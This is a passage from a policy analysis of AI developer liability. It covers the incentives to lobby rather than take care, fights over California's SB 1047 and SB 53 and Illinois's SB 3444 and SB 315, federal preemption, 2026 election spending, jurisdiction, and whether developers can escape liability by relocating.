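Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages against a developer that loses a case if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. The developer would also pay more if it had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, officers and directors of a company without such investigators could be personally liable. This would reach people who might otherwise walk away from a bankrupt company, although few executives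 could pay more than a tiny part of a catastrophic loss.

He also proposes penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete precaution that a comparable developer had adopted, if the precaution might plausibly have prevented it. This would make the standard clearer, since a company could look at what its rivals do. But it might make rivals less willing to publish new precautions, or tempt the whole industry to avoid expensive ones.

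If the first proposal penalized every undisclosed incident, the rule would be fairly clear, but it would punish a developer that had searched carefully and missed something, as Anthropic did in July. An exception for reasonable searches would spare that developer but bring back the vague standard. A court could more easily verify that a developer had hired independent investigators, but it would still have to decide whether they were competent and truly independent.

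These extra damages also depend on someone tracing the harm and winning the case, and they do little to deter a developer that could not pay the ordinary damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must give independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

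## When does it pay to lobby instead?

Developers can lobby the legislators who would have to enact the duties Ramakrishnan proposes. A developer that fears an existing vague standard can also lobby to change it instead of meeting it. Lobbying pays when a dollar spent on it reduces expected damages more than a dollar spent on care.

### A dollar on care and a dollar on politics

Suppose four developers each expect to pay $400 million in damages over the next few years, spread across all fifty states. One of them has $10 million to spend on either a monitoring system or a lobbying campaign. The monitoring system would cut its expected damages by $15 million, for a net gain of $5 million. The campaign would raise the chance of a federal law ending this liability by five percentage points. That increase is worth $20 million to the developer, for a net gain of $10 million, so the campaign is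 the better investment.

A campaign that costs k pays for itself if

Δp · s · L > k

where L is the damages that the law would save the whole industry, s is the developer's share of that saving, and Δp is the increase in the law's chance of passing. In the example, L is $1.6 billion, s is 25% and Δp is five percentage points.

All three are probably high for frontier AI. The liability at stake could be enormous, and one federal statute could remove it in every state, whereas a safety measure usually addresses one danger. Only a handful of companies would share the saving. If 100 equal firms shared it instead, the campaign would be worth $800,000 to each, and none would pay for it alone. The standard is also unsettled, so legislators can present a new law as filling a gap. That would be harder after several large verdicts, because the law would then take away a remedy that victims had already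 won.

Even a developer that can afford both monitoring and lobbying has less reason to take care if a new law might shield it from liability. If a law with a 40% chance of passing would remove liability for the harm that monitoring prevents, monitoring saves the developer only $9 million on average. That is less than monitoring costs, so the developer goes without it. If the law then passes, victims bear harm that monitoring would have prevented.

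### Clarity, a lower standard and immunity

A developer that lobbies over liability may want to learn what the law requires, to reduce what it requires, or to escape liability. Lobbyists have a reason to describe all three goals as "clarity." The table compares some of these goals using the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of $20 million.

| Law | Care ($ million) | Care plus expected damages ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) |
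|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard centred on 100 | 122 | 133 | 82 |
| Known standard of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Known standard of 130 | 130 | 130 | 77 |
| Known standard of 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

Immunity would leave the developer with no legal reason to spend anything.

The developer would prefer any known standard below about $133 million to the vague one, even though it expects courts to require only $100 million on average. This leads to the prediction that large firms will accept stricter rules if the rules are clear. With a standard deviation of $200 million, the developer would accept a known standard of up to about $147 million, although it currently spends only $84 million on care.

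The prediction fails for a developer that expects to pay for little of the harm. If it expects to pay for 20%, the vaguest standard costs it only about $71 million in care and damages, so it would oppose a clear standard of $100 million. Developers should therefore most favor clear rules for familiar harms that victims can trace, such as those alleged in *Raine*. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that it strongly supported SB 1119, a bill that sets specific child-safety rules for companion chatbots. That fits the prediction, though public anger over teenagers' deaths gave OpenAI another reason to support the bill.

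The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024) offers a milder reading, in which technology companies often seek regulation to reduce their own legal risk rather than to hurt rivals. On this reading, Meta backed federal rules on children's apps mainly because one federal law is easier to obey than many state laws and court cases.

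### Powerful defendants in court

A firm can also try to influence how courts apply existing law. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, argue that the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917 because large companies had learned to subvert the courts. They count delay, political pressure and hiring better lawyers as subversion, along with bribery and intimidation.

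In their model, a firm subverts the law whenever the penalty it faces exceeds the cost of subverting it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing if the firm skips it. The table shows the smallest penalty that would make the precaution worthwhile.

| Legal regime | When the firm pays | Smallest effective penalty |
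|---|---|---|
| Regulation | An inspector finds the precaution missing | $10 million ÷ 0.5 = $20 million |
| Negligence | An accident happens without the precaution | $10 million ÷ 0.02 = $500 million |
| Strict liability | Any accident happens | $10 million ÷ (0.02 − 0.01) = $1 billion |

If subverting the law costs $200 million, only regulation works. Courts rarely get to impose a penalty, so it must be huge to deter developers, and a huge penalty is worth spending $200 million to avoid.

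The problem grows with the size of the firm. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that precautions and harm grow in proportion to the business, while the cost of subversion stays the same. A firm more than ten times larger than the one in the example would therefore find it worthwhile to subvert even the regulator's penalty. Precedent also gives a company more to lose, because conceding one small claim invites similar ones. This may be why a developer would spend far more defending one family's suit than losing it could cost.

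They cite American industrial accidents, which were killing about 35,000 people a year by 1900. Families of the dead workers received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. In an 1866 case, *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad*, New York's highest court held that a railway that started a fire was liable only for the house next door. The court feared a liability so large that "no private fortune could be adequate" to meet it. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI catastrophe.

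No one has shown that AI companies bribe or intimidate judges, and modern courts are much harder to corrupt. The part of the model about lawful advantages, such as money for lawyers and politics, applies better to them. But *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that neither courts nor regulators are always the better choice, because interested parties can subvert both. A regulator of frontier AI would depend on a few companies for much of its expertise. In the journal version of their paper, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) wrote only that litigation "may be" more vulnerable than regulation.

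The model also helps explain which AI laws developers accept. They have endorsed state statutes with maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million, and have fought hardest over liability for catastrophes. But by the model's arithmetic, an inspector would need a $20 million fine to enforce a $10 million precaution, 20 times the lowest of those maximums.

### The "reasonable care" clause in California's SB 1047

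California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, set off a fight over a vague standard in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The July version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, with guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could have sought penalties before any harm occurred.

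Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators replaced most of this with liability after the fact. In its letter of 23 July, it proposed that each developer write and publish its own safety protocol. The state would punish a developer only for failing to publish or follow its protocol, making false statements about it, or posing an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe then occurred, the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

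Anthropic, a large developer, asked for a vague standard enforced after harm instead of enforcement in advance, the opposite of what the simple prediction implies. It said that nobody yet knew the best practices. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, so it feared that the state would enforce the wrong precautions. The bill's requirements were also unclear because the agency had not written its guidance, so Anthropic faced uncertainty under either approach.

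The proposal would also have spared developers penalties that they could certainly pay, while leaving them liable for damages that they might not be able to pay. A developer that expected to be judgment-proof in a catastrophe would have had a selfish reason to make the same request. We can't tell from the letter which motive mattered more, but Anthropic did want developers to share liability even when someone else had helped cause the disaster.

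Legislators accepted much of the proposal. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and listed factors for judging it, including the quality of the developer's protocol and its investigation of risks. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and dropped the proposed agency. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that tying published protocols to liability "creates real incentives" to take foreseeable risks seriously, though it still had concerns about enforcement before harm.

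Others wanted no bill. On 2 August, before the amendments, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called SB 1047 "troublingly vague". The firm objected to penalties of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and warned that developers might leave California. A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still asked Newsom for a veto, calling the requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). OpenAI also opposed the bill. Wiener replied that he was asking companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

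The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), and Newsom vetoed it in September. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) pointed out that courts can apply ordinary negligence law to developers without any new statute, so the vague standard remained after the veto. The bill would have stated clearly that developers owed a duty of care over catastrophic misuse, set out the factors for judging it, and given the state power to enforce it.

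Opponents who had complained of vagueness therefore ended up with law that was at least as vague. This makes sense if they expected that law to be more lenient. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the bill would create new liability because existing law limits what software developers owe, often through their contracts with users. SB 53, the bill's successor, left out liability for catastrophic harm. *SB 53 might actually pass*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls that liability the earlier bill's most controversial provision. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly backed it in August 2026, nearly a year after it became law and a month after the Hugging Face attack.

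### The Illinois liability shield

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in Illinois. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage, through weapons such as biological weapons or through an AI model's own criminal conduct. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests.

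Under the bill, a developer whose carelessness let an AI agent do $900 million of damage could have owed all of it, but would have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1.1 billion. The bill made the conditions for protection fairly clear, but it also lowered the standard from reasonable care to avoiding recklessness, and gave developers that had done the paperwork something close to immunity.

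Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported SB 3261, which combined published safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not commonly require intent or recklessness. Weil called the bill's liability shield "pretty indefensible".

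OpenAI then changed course. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability protection and had been "silent" on it when testifying for the bill. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the bill's sponsor had described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill stalled, and the Senate sent it back to a committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

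Both companies went on to support SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, which requires yearly independent audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. The House passed it unanimously. This case fits the prediction about large firms better, because two leading developers accepted a duty stricter than California's or New York's. But the audits check whether a developer follows its own safety policy, the fines are small, and neither company gave up any protection from lawsuits. A bill with a demanding safety standard backed by large damages would be a harder test of the prediction.

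### The campaign for federal preemption

A company gets the largest return on lobbying from federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because it has to win only once. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry were pressing for preemption in late 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI regulation, and New York's governor proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's (Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*). In May 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency rules in return for a moratorium on state AI laws.

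Companies usually justify preemption by citing the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international safety frameworks as complying with California law. That would simplify compliance, but it would also weaken the law if the other frameworks were less demanding. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) observes, however, that California, New York and Illinois have already essentially created a national framework. The patchwork is a bigger problem in tort law, as the parallel state suits against OpenAI show.

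A federal law that replaced fifty state standards with one would make the law clearer, whereas a moratorium that removed state standards without replacing them would make it more lenient. The effect also depends on whether Congress displaces only state AI statutes or ordinary negligence suits as well, since those suits account for most of the potential liability.

The campaign may have backfired. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer after SB 315 passed, argued that federal delay had given states time to pass stronger laws, and that safety campaigners would now refuse a federal deal without audits. On this view, the industry turned down better terms in 2025 than it could get in 2026. In the formula above, a failed campaign loses more than k if it also makes a stricter law more likely.

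### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' executives and investors also tried to influence who writes the laws by giving to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, opposed strict regulation and drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. OpenAI distanced itself from the network in May. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured safety laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

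White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million on the midterms. About $170 million of this came from crypto, leaving roughly $80 million from AI. If immunity were worth $10 billion to the AI industry, an $80 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of getting immunity by about 0.8 percentage points.

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and $21.3 million of that went on supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. The figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which tracked the spending through election filings for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises them. Bores lost in June. Nobody can show that the money decided the race, but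 legislators elsewhere may have taken it as a warning.

The networks' spending did little to help them in November. Only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so.

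Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) stresses voters' anger over data centres, which has little to do with liability. The elections therefore reveal little about what voters think of negligence law, but they do suggest that political spending on AI is a riskier investment than it looked in June.

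### When lobbying informs legislators

Some lobbying improves the law. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that one reading of SB 1047 would have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Anthropic also explained that developers cannot describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts months. Legislators then required developers to record specific tests before deployment rather than before training. The change helped developers and probably the public too, since a testing plan written too early would have been a poor guide to the finished model.

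Legislators can trust information from companies that lobby them more when those companies disagree. Illinois senators could weigh OpenAI's view of SB 3444 against that of Anthropic, which had similar expertise and exposure and told them it was a bad bill. But rivalry can also distort the positions companies take. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that OpenAI's support for SB 53 might help it keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Smaller companies are exempt from the heavier duties, so the law would burden other large developers more than start-ups.

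### Telling a request for clarity from a request for leniency

The best evidence is whether a company will accept a clear rule that requires more than it already does. A requirement to have a safety protocol was not such a rule in 2024, because most leading developers already had a protocol or had promised one. A requirement for independent audits comes closer to exceeding what companies already do.

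A company that wants only clarity also has no reason to seek protection for harm it has already caused, because a new law cannot guide a past decision. It should accept full liability for developers that break the clear rule. It should also spend its political money on supporting the same laws it supports in public letters. An arm of Leading the Future endorsed SB 315 only after the bill had passed, which is weak evidence of support.

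| Proposal | Would it make the law clearer? | Would a careless developer pay less? | Would it demand much that is new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 | Partly | Yes before harm, but not after a catastrophe | No |
| SB 3444, the Illinois shield | Yes | Yes, for the worst disasters | No |
| SB 315, the Illinois audit law | Partly | No | Yes, the audits |
| A moratorium on state AI laws | Only with a federal standard | Yes, unless the federal standard is as strict | Depends on the federal standard |

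Companies' behavior after a law changes is harder to interpret. A clearer standard can lead a developer to spend less on safety even if the standard is no more lenient, because the developer no longer needs a margin of safety. A fall in safety spending after a reform would therefore not prove that the developer had wanted leniency. Lobbying for a required level well below what it was already spending would be stronger evidence.

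## Can a developer escape by moving?

A developer that fails to change a law can try to move out of its reach. Whether this works depends on what triggers the law. Developers are mostly sued for negligence where the injury happens and where they sell, so moving the headquarters changes little. A law that applies only where a developer trains, stores or internally uses a model is much easier to avoid, because the developer can do those things somewhere else.

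### Where victims can sue

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, before it can decide a case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), people can normally sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or headquartered over anything it has done anywhere. This is why a family from Lebanon can sue OpenAI in California.

A court in any other state can hear a claim only if the company deliberately sought business there and the claim relates to that business. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a claim about a crash in Montana, although Ford had built the car elsewhere and first sold it in another state. Ford sold and serviced so many cars in Montana that it could expect to be sued over them there. A developer with paying users in every state is in much the same position when one of those users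 is harmed.

Victims who never used the product may find it harder to sue where they live. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test server in Virginia and attacks a hospital in Montana. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that injuring someone who lives in a state does not by itself give that state's courts power over the defendant. The hospital might have to sue in the developer's home state, or in a foreign court if the developer had moved abroad. Moving abroad would therefore help a developer most with accidental attacks on strangers, and it may already expect to pay for little of that harm.

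### Which law the court applies

A court does not always apply its own state's law. Some American states apply the law of the place of injury. Most others weigh several connections between the case and each state, but in personal injury cases they usually also apply the law of the place of injury. California's courts compare how strong an interest each state has in applying its own law. The general rule in the European Union is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs.

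Tesla's experience shows that moving to another state can do little to protect a company from liability. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 and its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found it partly responsible for a fatal crash in Florida involving its Autopilot software, and awarded about $243 million in damages against it.

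A new headquarters could matter more for punitive damages. Because these punish conduct, some courts consider where executives made the decisions at issue. Texas caps most punitive awards, while California has no fixed cap. If a victim had $1 million of economic losses and $10 million of other losses, the Texas cap would be $2.75 million. A developer that made its release decisions in Austin could argue that the Texas cap should apply, although a court elsewhere might disagree.

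### What triggers the state AI statutes

| Statute | Who or what it covers | Connection to the state required by the text |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
| Illinois's SB 315, filing duty | Large frontier developers | The developer develops, deploys or operates a model at least partly in Illinois |
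| Illinois's SB 315, other duties | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | None |

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, does not limit its duties to developers with an office, a data centre or customers in the state. Read literally, it would cover a company in Shanghai that sold nothing in America. Courts are unlikely to go that far, because California's Supreme Court presumes that a state statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless legislators made clear that it should. Illinois courts apply a similar presumption, which would apply to the engrossed bill published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer that left either state could therefore dispute how far these duties still applied to it.

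The amended text of New York's statute, published by the State Senate, explicitly covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the statute from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade.

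The same limit leaves a gap because it applies to each model separately. A model that a developer trains and uses only in Texas falls outside New York's law, even if the developer's public chatbot has a million users in Manhattan. But "in part" is broad, so the law would probably cover the Texas model if engineers had worked on it from a New York office.

States can influence what happens outside their borders by setting conditions on sales. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A state could similarly require anyone selling a model there to have tested it during training. Such a condition would not cover a model that the developer never sells.

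This limitation may soon matter more. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Governor Newsom recommended independent testing throughout training and development, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, promised to work on the recommendations with legislators from January. The present statute mostly requires documents and reports, so a developer gains little by avoiding it. A cap on a developer's most valuable research would give it a much stronger reason to do that research elsewhere.

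### The price of each way out

A move pays for itself if

a · D > M

where D is the developer's expected damages and penalties, a is the share of them that the move would avoid, and M is the cost of moving. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, earns 12% of it in California, and expects to pay $400 million in damages over the next few years.

| Way out | Rough cost | What the developer might avoid |
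|---|---|---|
| Move the headquarters to another state | $1 billion, if disruption costs 5% of a year's revenue | Some punitive damages, and suits in California over injuries elsewhere |
| Change the state of incorporation | A few million dollars in fees, and a shareholder vote | The old state's rules on directors and shareholders |
| Train or use a model elsewhere | Small, if computing power is available there | New York's duties for models kept out of the state, and perhaps future Californian limits |
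| Put risky work in a separate company | Legal fees, and possibly control of the work | Some liability for the parent company |
| Withhold a product from California | $2.4 billion of revenue a year | Most claims by users there |

Moving the headquarters would not be worthwhile for this developer even if it eliminated all expected damages. Changing the state of incorporation is cheap but does almost nothing to reduce liability for injuries to the public. Training the model elsewhere is the best value for money of the three, but it does not protect the developer from negligence suits over the finished model.

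A separate company can shield a parent's assets from victims' claims, but it does not easily escape the statutes. California and Illinois count the combined revenue of companies under common control toward the $500 million threshold for large developers. An earlier version of New York's law went further by letting regulators pursue those behind companies set up in bad faith, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. New York has since replaced that version, and the new section on violations does not include this power.

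A developer's surest protection from its users' claims is to withhold the product, and vague law can make that worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, a developer spent $100 million on care under a known standard and $133 million on care and damages under a moderately vague one. If it sold in only one market and earned $120 million there before those costs, it would stay under the known standard and leave under the vague one, even though courts would require the same care on average under both.

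A global developer is less likely to leave, because it needs most of the same safeguards for its other markets. Leaving would save it only the $11 million of expected damages and perhaps a little spending on care, so it would keep selling. A developer is most likely to withdraw when a market requires expensive precautions that it does not need anywhere else.

### What keeps developers where they are

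The need for skilled staff is the strongest reason for a developer to stay where it is. When OpenAI considered leaving California in 2025, the concentration of its researchers in San Francisco made a move difficult, according to Stocktwits' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan*. California also does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who did not want to move to Texas could join a rival in the same city.

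*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View and that key leaders had moved there. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. Google evidently cared more about being near its managers and engineers than about avoiding that law, but the law's duties were light, so the move is weak evidence of how Google would respond to a demanding one.

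Computing power is more mobile. A developer that rents it can direct a training run from San Francisco on machines in another state. Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, after Google and Anthropic had together committed $26 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). Data centres can also be built abroad, and OpenAI announced projects in Abu Dhabi and Norway in 2025. But American export controls restrict where companies can send the most advanced chips, which rules out some of the places with the least regulation.

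If California regulated what researchers do at their desks, a developer could not escape the rules by moving only its machines. But a developer whose AI agents did most of its research could move that work out of the state while relocating far fewer people. The staff who now tie developers to California would then have less influence over where the research took place.

### Evidence from factories and doctors

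The best evidence on relocation comes from air pollution regulation. US federal law sets stricter requirements for factories in counties whose air fails national standards. Becker and Henderson's *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000) found that these requirements reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Michael Greenstone estimated in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (2002) that the affected counties lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years relative to other counties. He warned that some of those jobs had probably moved to cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller.

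Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that stricter US environmental rules led affected American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

Studies of medical malpractice differ on whether limiting liability increases the supply of doctors. Kessler, Sage and Becker's *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services* (2005) found that directly limiting liability increased the number of doctors in a state by 3.3% after three years. Hyman, Silver and colleagues' *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* (2015) found no evidence that Texas's 2003 damage cap had increased the supply, though politicians credited it with attracting thousands of doctors.

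A developer can escape a law triggered by the place of training by using a data centre elsewhere, just as a factory can escape stricter pollution rules by moving to the next county. Both can still sell to the same customers. To escape negligence law, the developer would have to give up those customers too. Even the small effect of liability standards on where doctors practise probably overstates their effect on where a developer puts its headquarters, because a doctor who moves to another state treats patients there, which changes the law that applies.

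New plants were also much easier to redirect than existing ones. Developers are constantly building new data centres, so a strict law on training could change where the next ones go without anyone closing an office.

### Threats to leave California

During the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Andreessen Horowitz gave a similar warning, but it objected to both the bill's vagueness and its large penalties, so its warning does not show which would have made developers leave. Senator Wiener pointed out that the bill applied regardless of where a developer had its headquarters. A company that moved would still have been covered unless it also stopped doing business in California.

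In 2025, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring of its for-profit business, which had $19 billion of funding at risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Rob Bonta could object to the restructuring because, as California's attorney general, he oversees charitable assets. The discussions did not concern a liability standard. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

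OpenAI spent months emphasising its importance to California's economy. Sam Altman then told Attorney General Rob Bonta that the company would neither leave the state nor sue if he blocked its restructuring, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*. Bonta agreed not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must keep its headquarters in California only as far as its directors' duties allow, so the state has no guarantee that it will stay. The company must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move its headquarters, and it also made commitments on safety oversight.

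### Products withheld from the European Union

Companies have actually withheld products from Europe, though usually over data protection or competition law rather than negligence.

| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after about 180 other countries and territories | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
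| Meta's Llama models that could interpret images | Meta withheld them from EU developers in 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Reached EU iPhones in April 2025, about five months after the United States | Uncertainty about the EU's competition rules for large platforms |

Meta's case is the best evidence that uncertainty itself can keep a product out of a market. The company told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it was concerned about how European privacy law applied to training data. It still planned to release the model in Britain, which had almost identical privacy law, because it saw less uncertainty there. But Meta may also have expected British regulators to be more lenient, and a company has reason to call a law unclear when it dislikes how regulators are likely to apply it.

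Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, publicly doubted Apple's explanation and took its decision as an admission that the new features would restrict competition. If she was right, Apple was avoiding a strict rule that it understood well. Apple's features and Bard both eventually arrived in Europe, so the main loss to Europeans was the delay.

These companies faced regulators who could impose fines linked to worldwide revenue before anyone had won a lawsuit. A possible jury verdict several years later is a less immediate reason to delay a release.

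### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The EU also dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue AI providers. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* summarises the terms). Developers would probably have paid for a larger share of the harm they caused, though the directive would not have made the standard of care much clearer.

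The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, shortly after the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have contributed but notes that the proposal was already struggling. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that one of the Parliament's committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reports that some legislators and member states tried to save it. The formal notice, published on 6 October 2025, gave the lack of any foreseeable agreement as the reason, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

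None of this shows that a threat to leave Europe led the Commission to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. Wiggin reported that Axel Voss, who had led the Parliament's work on it, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and an approach that only helped large technology companies. Victims can still sue under national negligence law, which differs between countries. They will also be able to claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim against its importer or its European representative, so a developer cannot avoid the revised directive simply by having no European headquarters.

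### Why an empty threat can still work

A state that loses a developer loses all the local jobs and taxes, but most of the people a stricter law would protect live elsewhere. A legislature that considers only its own residents will reject the law if

p · V > c · H

where p is the chance that the law drives the developer out, V is what the state would lose, H is the harm that the law would prevent nationwide, and c is the share of that harm that falls on the state's residents.

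OpenAI's agreement with Bonta puts the company's economic benefit to California at more than $1 billion a year. If legislators see a 5% chance that a law would cost the state $1 billion a year, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Suppose the law would prevent $300 million of harm a year nationwide. Californians are about 12% of the population, so their share would be about $36 million, and the legislature would reject the law. Rejecting it would leave the country worse off, because the harm would continue, while most of the jobs California stood to lose would have reappeared in another state.

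Even if the developer does not intend to leave, it can raise legislators' estimate of p by letting journalists hear that executives have discussed a move, because legislators know less about its plans than it does. Newsom began his message vetoing SB 1047 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them, so it is unclear whether the fear of losing companies influenced him.

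Similar laws elsewhere make a developer's threat to leave less believable, since it gains little by leaving California for New York or Illinois if it would face nearly the same duties there. But it could still move unreleased models to a state without such a law, or to another country that wants the data centres. A government that wants to regulate internal research therefore has more reason to take the threat seriously than one that wants developers to pay for injuries to its residents.

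## Would clear rules, safe harbours or strict liability work better?

Developers can't avoid most negligence suits by moving, so legislators have some freedom to change the standard for liability. They could write clear rules in advance, or offer a safe harbour, which exempts firms that meet stated conditions from some or all liability. Or they could impose strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, so that nobody has to decide what care was reasonable.

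### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow compared what the two kinds of law cost. A rule costs more to write, because officials have to study the problem before anyone acts. A standard costs more to use, because firms pay for advice about what it means and courts have to work out its content. A rule is therefore cheaper if

n · d > K

where K is the extra cost of writing it, n is the number of decisions it will govern before it goes out of date, and d is the saving on each decision.

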